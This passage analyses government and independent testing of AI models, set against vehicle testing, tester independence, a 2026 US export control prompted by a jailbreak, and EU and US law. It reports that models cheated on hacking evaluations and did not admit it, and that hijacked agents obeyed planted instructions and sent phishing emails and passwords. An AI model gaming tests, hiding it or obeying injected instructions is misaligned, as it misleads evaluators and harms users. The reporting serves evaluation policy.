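Models can also be copied, so one can reach millions of people on the day of its release, while a maker has to build vans one at a time. A regulator can order a small fleet of vans off the road in a day, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies. If testers find a fault a week later, it will remain in those copies for anyone to exploit.

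Copying also helps the tester because every copy of a model starts out the same, while vans leave the factory with small differences and their brakes wear. Testers can reset a model to exactly the same starting point and rerun it thousands of times a day. If a short question cost one cent to run, 300,000 answers without a failure would bound the failure rate at one in 100,000. They would cost $3,000, which is too little to stage 300,000 emergency stops on a track.

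The advantage shrinks for long tasks. At $1,000 an attempt, $1 million buys 1,000 attempts, and if none succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.3%. Repetition also reduces only random error. If the model recognised the test or the questions missed the dangerous ability, another 300,000 answers would make the tester more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Evaluators also have to check what a model did during a test, because successful cheating can make it look more capable than it is. Every model in UK AISI's analysis of its hacking tests tried to cheat some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions. The models did not reliably admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. The institute's staff therefore review transcripts by hand before it publishes results.

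Checking whether scores can be believed does not become cheaper just because the test runs do. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts from the July attack and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. It estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing. A government team with two weeks before a release may need more time to check the scores than to run the tests.

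## Independence from the companies under test

Checking a score takes skilled people, computing power and close access to the product, and testers often get some of these from the company whose product they are testing. That company may pay or advise the tester, supply its staff, help write the test, own part of the test, or decide how much of the product the tester can see. Each of these ties gives the tester something to lose by reporting a poor result, though none proves that a result is wrong.

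### What companies pay for at Mcity

Mcity is a 32-acre proving ground at the University of Michigan, with mock streets, a traffic light and a roundabout. The university and Michigan's transport department put about $10 million into the site, which opened in July 2015. According to METRO Magazine, 15 companies then joined as "Leadership Circle" members, committing $1 million each over three years, and 33 joined as affiliates, committing $150,000 each. These commitments total about $20 million, twice what the track had cost.

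Any organisation could use the track, but members and university researchers had priority. Affiliates' fees also gave them access to on-road and off-road test programmes and a place in some working groups and research projects (Gardner Web). Leadership Circle members had a larger role, which included helping to "shape key standards" (ITS International). Members can also serve on the technology advisory board of a related transport research centre that shares Mcity's director (Mcity). An advisory board has less power than a governing one, but its members can still influence which questions researchers study.

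Mcity has since become less dependent on fees. It had 68 member companies in its first three-year term and 26 in its third, according to its director's letter. Fees paid for just over $25 million of university research in ten years, while federal agencies provided more than $50 million in the last three, which is more than six times as much per year. With fewer members, Mcity could still become more anxious to please those that remain.

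The American Center for Mobility, at Willow Run in Michigan, is a non-profit company. Its founders include the state's transport department, its economic development corporation, the University of Michigan and an association of the state's business leaders. State money helped to build it, and in 2017 Toyota, Ford and Hyundai each pledged $5 million. Carmakers are therefore both sponsors and potential customers, and some of the founders exist to bring business to Michigan. This arrangement suits a place where engineers go to improve a product, but it would suit an inspector much less well, because a reputation for failing cars might send customers to a track in another state.

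### Mcity's proposed safety assessment

After two deaths in 2018 damaged confidence in self-driving vehicles, Mcity (2019) also outlined a test intended to show whether a vehicle is fit for public roads. The ABC Test is an independent track assessment to be used alongside simulation and road testing. Its name stands for accelerated evaluation (which concentrates on common risky situations), behaviour competence, and corner cases (rare and difficult situations). Mcity suggested that the test could become a model for a voluntary standard.

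The current version of the assessment has two parts. In the Driver Licensing Test, the vehicle has to respond correctly in controlled situations. The Driving Intelligence Test puts it among road users who behave more naturally and includes many dangerous encounters, so that testers can estimate how often it would crash. The two parts together have roughly 50 tests and hundreds of driving scenarios, according to an opinion article by Mcity in The Hill.

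Mcity tried both parts on its own research vehicles, which run open-source driving software. It has also put several commercial systems through the licensing test and found faults that required software changes. This is fair evidence that a centre with industry members can still find fault with industry products. But when a test is voluntary, a developer can decline to take it, or fix a fault without disclosing it.

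Mcity developed the assessment "along with its partners in the automotive industry", according to Metromode's *By creating safety best practices, Mcity builds public trust in AVs*. Carmakers know where driving software struggles, so their help probably made the tests more realistic. It also gave them a chance to influence which tests were chosen, as robot makers had when they helped develop ISO 13482. For example, a company whose cars detect pedestrians well but hesitate at left turns would prefer a test made up mostly of pedestrian scenarios.

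Mcity's directors have differed over who should be in charge of safety assessment. Huei Peng, who led Mcity when it proposed the ABC Test, thought researchers and developers should keep that role, according to Metromode. The present director, Henry Liu, told reporters in 2024 that the country needed a regulation, or perhaps a voluntary test, and gave the example of a left turn at a junction without a protected signal (Fortune, 2024). Mcity says others could run its tests at any suitably equipped site, so a regulator could adopt the method without using Mcity or its members' money.

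### Buying the car from a dealer

NHTSA avoids most of these ties because its compliance office buys new vehicles from dealers and sends them to contract laboratories. The manufacturer does not pick the vehicle, so it cannot send one with specially strengthened doors. The laboratory follows a published procedure that sets conditions such as the crash speed and the position of the dummies. NHTSA may ask the manufacturer for set-up details, such as the reference point for a seat, but it does not need permission to run the test.

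Suppose NHTSA buys the small delivery van and counts 88 stops where the rule requires 95. The agency checks the laboratory's work and asks the manufacturer for the evidence behind its certification. If the manufacturer accepts the failure, it must report it to NHTSA within five working days, notify owners and repair the vans for free. If it disputes the result, NHTSA can hear its arguments, order a recall and go to court to enforce the order. The manufacturer can also ask to be excused by arguing that the failure does not matter for safety. That argument might succeed for a misprinted label, but probably not for a van that hits children.

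The main weakness of this system is that it operates after sale, when thousands of vans may already be on the road. NHTSA can afford to test only some models each year, and it can test them only against existing standards, none of which covers how well a self-driving system drives. Liu called American vehicle regulation "reactive" because the government investigates self-driving cars only after serious incidents.

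Even NHTSA's testing is not completely separate from industry. Calspan, which has crash-tested cars for NHTSA, was among Mcity's first affiliates. Laboratories with expensive crash equipment need more than one customer, and most of the other customers are carmakers. NHTSA protects its independence by buying the vehicle, paying for the test and deciding what to do about the result.

A government can also buy access to a commercial AI model, but it gets less control than it has over a van it buys for testing. It owns the van, whereas a closed model stays on the developer's computers, where the developer may see the tester's questions, close the account or change the model between runs. An open-weight model is more like the van, because the tester can keep a copy and run it in private.

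### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI did not need the consent of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI to test their open-weight models. Its first large evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). The best American model did better on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks.

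The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI planted malicious instructions in the material that AI agents were working with. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey them as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

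The government presented these findings as a national victory. Announcing them, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, repeated that warning alongside the test results. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objected that the evaluation contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft in the models. Hartford makes AI models and so has an interest in open ones, but the distinction between a vulnerable model and a malicious one is sound. A model that strangers can easily hijack endangers its users whichever country it comes from.

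The choice of tests could also favour one side. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The administration's AI plan had asked for such a test, and the result is useful, but questions built from one government's talking points can detect only that government's influence.

CAISI took more care to rule out bias in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, CAISI fixed its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those on which DeepSeek did well. It ran the model on cloud processors with the developer's recommended settings. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that a mistake in its set-up was not lowering the model's scores.

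To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. GPT-5.5 would therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

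CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched American models that were only two months old. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. DeepSeek V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests, but fell furthest behind GPT-5.5 on a cyber test and a programming test that CAISI had developed. The programming test is private, so DeepSeek could not have trained on it, but outsiders also cannot check whether it is fair.

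Some of CAISI's findings favoured the Chinese developers. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called Moonshot's model the most capable from China when it came out in November 2025, and reported that it scored 93.1% on a mathematics contest, compared with 91.8% for GPT-5. It also reported that the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, though an agency determined to embarrass China could have published only the Chinese-language figure.

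The stronger evidence of national bias is that the evaluations of named models NIST has listed since September 2025 are of Chinese models, with American ones as the comparison. The public can read a report devoted to the flaws of DeepSeek's model, including how easily it can be jailbroken, but there is no similar report on OpenAI's or Anthropic's. American companies that lend CAISI unreleased models have a claim to confidentiality that DeepSeek never had a chance to negotiate. That may explain the imbalance without any wish to protect American companies, but the public record is equally uneven either way.

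### Ownership, test design and staff

The US government has also relied on a private evaluator with close ties to the industry. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside company to evaluate models on its behalf. Scale's main business was preparing training data for AI developers, so it would be testing its own customers' models. In June 2025 Meta, which makes frontier models, paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work but kept a seat on Scale's board.

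Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, which limits its formal control, but it still gains if Scale prospers. Scale has since built the DualChem benchmark with CAISI, and a developer that saw the unpublished questions early would have an unfair advantage. Even without misconduct, Meta's stake could make rival developers doubt that the benchmark is fair, just as Toyota would be hard to persuade that a crash laboratory half owned by Ford ran fair tests.

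Companies also influence evaluations by deciding which tests exist. *Under the radar?*, a 2024 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that the way developers and others evaluate large AI models suited companies better than the public or regulators. Companies have commercial reasons to prioritize measuring performance or embarrassing failures over harms to people who are not their customers.

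That criticism applies less to state testers, which choose their own topics. UK AISI's work on biology and cyberattacks does not look designed to sell models. But state testers still borrow benchmarks from industry. OpenAI developed FrontierScience, one of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first on it with 79%, while DeepSeek V4, at 74%, beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 also came first or tied for first on the other eight benchmarks, so the result gives little reason to suspect the test. It would still be better for CAISI to show that its ranking holds without FrontierScience.

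Staff are harder to separate from industry, because few people outside the leading laboratories have worked on frontier models. Collin Burns, whom the Commerce Department chose to lead CAISI in April 2026, had been a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Federal ethics rules bar employees from matters in which they have a financial interest and, generally for a year, from matters involving a recent employer. These rules could keep CAISI's director out of evaluations of one of the few leading AI companies, while a similar recusal at a car regulator would affect only a small part of an official's work.

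Nobody found out how well those rules would have worked, because Burns was gone within days. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the Commerce Department selected Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the hiring process. In a letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote that the administration had ousted Burns after four days and that many people blamed its hostility to Anthropic (Khanna, 2026). If they are right, the director's past at a laboratory caused trouble for CAISI because of how the government reacted to it.

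### Pressure from the government itself

A tester that is independent of companies can still depend on officials who want those companies to succeed. Until 1996, for example, the FAA had a legal duty to promote air travel as well as keep it safe. That year, a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing 110 people. Critics said the FAA had been too lenient with the airline, and Congress removed promotion from the agency's mandate. CAISI's mandate similarly combines testing American models with helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards (NIST).

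Members of both parties have objected to how officials control CAISI's findings. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had to stop publishing its results on frontier models. Budd (2026) supported the administration's security aims but asked it to allow publication where possible, partly because CAISI's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. An executive order that month had authorized the director of the National Security Agency to decide when to share classified assessments of models' cyber abilities with developers and researchers.

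In a letter seven weeks later, Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on Chinese censorship and propaganda, and asked why it had removed documents about its agreements with companies. If the reports are accurate, the restrictions applied even to findings that supported the administration's case against China. Favouritism towards American companies is then a less complete explanation for the restrictions, and a general wish to control information is more likely.

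The halt in publication that ABC News reported in November was not complete. NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with harmful aims. CAISI can apparently still publish methods and some findings on foreign models. Outsiders cannot tell which other findings it has held back, and a company with a clean CAISI report cannot easily prove that officials did not tone it down.

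### What a distant tester misses

Cutting every tie with industry would make testers more independent but, in some cases, much less useful. CAISI and UK AISI found this when they tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July but was not due to publish its weights until 27 July. The way the model was hosted limited the institutes to a selection of their cyber tests, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their estimate of its overall cyber ability came from one benchmark of 41 tasks and was less certain than their estimates for other models.

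In the same comparison, the testers used versions of the American closed models with the main safeguards switched off, so refusals lowered their scores less. The strongest American models reached full control of the target program in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, they completed an average of 28.5 of 32 steps, against 17 for Kimi K3. The gap is large enough to be meaningful despite considerable uncertainty, but the missing tests would have mattered a great deal if Kimi K3 had come close to the American models.

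Kimi K3 also completed the entire network attack in one of ten attempts, and Moonshot's safeguards did not prevent the attempts. A cooperative developer might have learned this before release and acted on it. Moonshot's customers had already had the model for a week when the institutes published their results.

Companies also have knowledge that an agency cannot buy. A developer's engineers can explain that a low score comes from a badly configured tool, or that an earlier version of the model behaved strangely in training. An agency would make more mistakes if it refused to talk to these engineers, and would struggle to run the tests if it refused to hire them. Some critics of close relationships with industry underrate this dependence because the state has had decades to train its own experts in other fields, such as crash testing.

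The benefits of cooperation come mostly from access, conversation and recruitment. A tester can have all three without taking the company's money, selling it a stake or letting it veto a report. The risk of losing access is harder to manage. UK AISI has no recourse when a developer withholds a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, and a tester that expects to need access to a developer's next model may soften its criticism of the current one.

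### Accreditation, published criteria and the right to publish

Testing laboratories in other industries have long charged the companies whose products they test. Many seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for laboratory competence that allows such payment. An outside accreditation body examines whether the laboratory can carry out particular methods properly, and rechecks periodically. The laboratory must look for threats to its impartiality and deal with them, validate its methods, estimate the uncertainty of its results and keep records that would let someone repeat the work.

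NIST already runs an accreditation programme of this kind. Companies that sell encryption products to the federal government pay an accredited laboratory to test the products, and a government programme reviews the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate. A similar system could let private firms test AI models under public supervision. It would also require a firm in Scale's position to identify Meta's stake as a threat to its impartiality and explain how it was addressing that threat.

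Accreditation works best when the method is settled. An assessor can check whether a laboratory measured the speed of a crash correctly, but AI testers still disagree about how to draw out a model's abilities. The British and American institutes ranked o1 differently in 2024, although both were competent. Accrediting today's methods too firmly could give a weak test undue authority. Assessors could begin with what is easier to judge, such as record-keeping, conflicts of interest and whether another laboratory gets the same score.

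Published criteria protect a tester from pressure to move the pass mark once the results are known. NHTSA can publish its whole procedure. An AI tester has to keep many questions private, but it can still announce the subjects, the scoring and the level that would cause concern. CAISI could also file its list of benchmarks with an outside body before each evaluation, so that readers could confirm it chose them in advance.

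A right to publish matters most when the result is unwelcome. Software security researchers customarily give a product's maker time to fix a flaw before they publish the details. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally allows 90 days. An agreement on AI testing could give developers a similar delay and let them remove trade secrets and dangerous instructions, but not suppress the finding. The universities in the FAA's drone research alliance already have to publish despite their nondisclosure agreements with companies.

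Such an agreement would protect CAISI from developers but not from the White House. Protection from politicians usually needs a law, and often a long fixed term for the person in charge. The head of GAO serves for 15 years, and its auditors have criticised the FAA under presidents of both parties. Money set aside by Congress would help too. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a draft bill that would authorise $100 million for CAISI, ten times its present budget, but the bill's sponsors had not introduced it. With that money, CAISI could pay for more of its own experts and computing, and would need to borrow less of either from the companies it tests.

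## How government findings on AI models gain legal force

Even a well-funded, independent tester can find a dangerous fault in a model and have no way to make the developer fix it. A finding binds the developer only if a law attaches a consequence to it, such as a fine or a ban on release. The European Union has such a law for general-purpose models, and the United Kingdom does not. American states mostly require developers to report on themselves. The US federal government has no such law either, but in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours. That decision seems to have had little to do with the results from the government's own testers.

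### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, largely in response. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are above the threshold. Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to let the government examine those models early.

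The government can have access to the model for up to 30 days, ending when the developer gives it to "trusted partners", which get it early partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure. The public gets the model later, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have it before then.

A bad result has no legal consequence under the order. A developer can decline to take part without penalty, and one clause states that the order does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without a statute, and that the courts would have stopped it immediately. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more hopeful about the benchmark, because any future mandatory system would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous.

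### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of cyber defenders. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's lawsuit for government records, states that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply.

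The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the Export Administration Regulations the most likely source. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Commerce can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without the public consultation that a new rule needs. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Wilful violations of export law can bring prison terms of up to 20 years, so Anthropic had good reason to comply before raising any objections.

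The rules probably do not stretch this far. A model's weights are the easiest part to treat as technology, but customers never receive them, so a control on the weights would mainly shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be the ones who could repair the safeguards. The government could instead treat dangerous answers as exports, since the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled products such as software for cyberattacks. That would not by itself justify blocking harmless answers. To ban all foreign use, the Commerce Department would have to argue that the safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, or that using a model from abroad is itself an export.

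Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use software running on American servers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it. The Harvard Law Review also calls the rules a strained fit, and notes that in 2025 the administration rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

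The Commerce Department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let named American organisations use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place. On 30 June the department lifted the remaining restrictions, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The part that test results played

The government had already tested the models. Anthropic says that American officials, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards before launch, and that none found a universal jailbreak. A finding by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, set off the export control. They had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case the model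 also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, mentions similar reports from several other companies.

The two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or take the model down. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, but a competent laboratory could check this claim in days.

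CAISI was the obvious laboratory to do so. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and that its director reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But the outcome depended on a contest for influence among the president's advisers, and CAISI's evaluations apparently had little effect. The Council on Foreign Relations records two explanations unrelated to the jailbreak. Some people blamed Anthropic for giving a South Korean telecommunications company access without White House permission, and others saw the order as a continuation of the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

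Test results may have mattered more when the government lifted the control. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the government's own testers approved of the safeguards that were already in place when Commerce imposed the control.

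The department gave other reasons in its letter of 30 June. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the department relied on a new assessment of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, and on Anthropic's promises to report security risks and agree release procedures with the government. The department kept the right to reimpose the control if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed. CAISI's work may have informed the assessment, but no published criterion connected a test score to either decision.

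The lack of a common scale for jailbreaks made the dispute harder to settle. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. Sacks would presumably have scored it much higher. An agreed scale would have narrowed their disagreement to a particular score, which an outside tester could have measured.

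### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. Instead, it limited access to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, OpenAI said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a wide launch.

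No order compelled OpenAI to wait, and no test result is known to have prompted the request. Transformer describes CAISI as peripheral to both the delay and the approval. But OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best products. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress concludes that the export control now works as an implicit threat behind every such request. His think tank opposes the administration on most things, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from the right on the day of the limited release.

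Although the two cases felt much like licensing to the companies, the term describes the law poorly. A licensing authority has to decide on applications under stated criteria, and a company it turns down can usually appeal. OpenAI had no criteria to meet and no decision to appeal. It could also have launched anyway and challenged Commerce to defend its reading of the export rules in court. The arrangement has lasted partly because neither OpenAI nor, apparently, the government wanted to find out how a judge would rule.

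### A framework the public cannot read

The White House finished its voluntary framework at the end of July and showed it to selected companies in meetings. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies agreed to it. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed at those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but defines neither condition clearly. During the 30-day review, the developer would have to limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to act on them.

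Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. It argued that the president had ordered only the benchmarking to be classified, and that officials could not reasonably treat the framework as secret after describing it to private companies. In September the government handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that they revealed very little. On 30 October the government refused to release the rest. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government withheld 30 records in full, including the seven-page framework. One of the exemptions it claimed is for classified information.

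*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what this leaves unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating developer may share its model with foreign governments. The last question arose for the British institute in September, when the White House asked it to wait its turn.

### European powers over general-purpose models

The EU AI Act has the clearest legal route from a finding to a penalty. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by issuing an alert about a systemic risk, meaning one that could do serious damage across the European market.

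If the evaluation finds a serious problem, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer disobeys or refuses access to the model, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Developers' duties under these rules began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began must comply by August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Those requirements are separate from the rules on general-purpose models.

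The Commission has already gained access to one important model by agreement. PPC Land reports that the Commission confirmed a deal with Anthropic for access to Mythos on 1 June, two months before it could fine anyone. Anthropic knew that the power to fine was coming, which may have helped, but the deal does not show how the Commission would fare against a developer that refused. An American export control can also forbid a company to hand over a model that the Commission demands.

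### British plans without a statute

In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the British government would legislate to make developers' testing agreements binding and to turn the institute into an arm's-length body. Two years later there is still no such law, so none of the institute's findings triggers a legal duty.

British findings seem to have had more practical effect than American ones. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. The comparison may be unfair, because CAISI could have passed on its findings in secret. But UK AISI also works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to other regulators' work, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI. An official who sees a worrying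 result can therefore take it to somebody with authority, though this access depends on who holds the posts.

### State laws and developers' own reports

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's violation of its own framework. The state does not test the models itself. Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they may lawfully use none.

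New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar design, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Both laws resemble the American system of self-certification for cars, but lack its compliance tests. A company writes its own standard, measures itself against it and reports the result. The state can punish the company for lying or for breaking its commitments, which gives developers a reason to promise only what they are sure they can deliver.

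Illinois has gone further with a law signed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. Auditors will check the developer's paperwork, but confirming that a company followed its procedures does not establish that its model is safe. European inspectors likewise do not establish that a vehicle is safe by approving its maker's safety management system, and they go on to test the vehicle.

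### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill that comes closest to type approval, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. The bill, which has not become law, would bar developers from deploying an advanced AI system unless they took part in an evaluation programme at the Energy Department, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

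The AI Security and Innovation Act has made more progress and would require much less. The House science committee considered it in late June 2026. According to Transformer, it would write CAISI's existing duties into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether the centre should have more authority. Companies could still ignore CAISI's findings, but the White House would find it harder to abolish or sideline the centre.

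A broader draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have CAISI license private auditors and require frontier developers to hire one. Developers would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft lost most of its Democratic support because it would also override some state laws. Conner describes two other bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to define when the government may restrict a model. Bills that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

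### Whether binding tests make companies less candid

The older test facilities give little support to the claim, made by people who favour advisory testing, that a developer will show more to a tester who cannot punish it. The voluntary American proving grounds shared no data, while companies in Singapore keep providing data to a regulator that can stop their vehicles.

The Fable episode complicates both sides of this argument. Amazon's researchers reported a flaw, as a good security team should, and within days of the launch their report had helped shut down a product in which their employer had a large stake. The next team to find such a flaw may be more cautious about whom it tells. Anthropic, on the other hand, became more forthcoming. It promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, give officials earlier access to models and safeguards, and supply computing for government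 tests. But it made these promises while its best products were under restriction, so they are better evidence of what pressure can obtain than of goodwill.

A law could at least compel companies to report incidents. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports from AI companies have proved insufficient and that the government needs mandatory reporting and the power to investigate. American robotaxi operators must already report crashes, and they still publish extra data when it makes them look good.

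### Whether binding rules can keep up

Advisory testers can change their methods at once, while binding rules can take years. Part 108, the American drone rule, was still unfinished more than two years after Congress demanded it. A legal pass mark for AI models that took as long would be obsolete well before it came into force.

A binding system can leave some details outside the law, however. LTA's order to Grab, for example, did not require a new edition of Singapore's technical guidelines. A statute on AI could likewise set the parts that change slowly, such as the duty to submit a model and the right to appeal, and let the tester choose the tasks. The EU similarly puts duties in the Act and much of the practical detail in a code of practice that is easier to revise.

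If the tester may change both the tasks and the pass mark, a developer cannot know what the law requires until it has failed. Robot makers faced a mild version of this problem under ISO 13482, which required them to make collisions safe without specifying how hard a robot could hit someone.

### Consequences and equal treatment

The case for binding tests is strongest where a company has a reason to deny the result. Volkswagen confessed to its emissions software only when regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models. Without that threat, accurate measurements would probably not have been enough to make it confess. NHTSA's procedure for a failed compliance test is also useful because the manufacturer knows in advance what will follow, including how it can contest the finding.

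Binding tests should also treat companies alike, since products with the same result face the same rule. Anthropic counted at least eight other models that could write the exploit code Fable wrote. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. The administration responds that Anthropic was asked to fix the problem and refused. But a rule based on refusal would have to specify what a company must fix and how quickly, and no such rule existed.

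Rules that are formally equal can still have unequal effects. The cost of certification weighed most on small robot makers, and it would weigh on small AI developers too. The exclusion of open models is a larger gap. DeepSeek or Moonshot can publish weights without American review, while an American company with a closed model of the same ability waits up to 30 days. Open models are excluded for the practical reason that nobody can recall published weights, but for the same reason a test before release would be more valuable for an open model than for a closed one.

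### Unpublished discretion

The American arrangement of 2026 has lost much of the appeal of advisory testing, because a company can no longer assume that cooperation is safe. Anthropic let the government test its models before launch, and they were still shut down. The arrangement also lacks the main benefits of binding tests, since the threshold is not public and the case that led to the shutdown did not depend on a government test. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst version of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after the fact.

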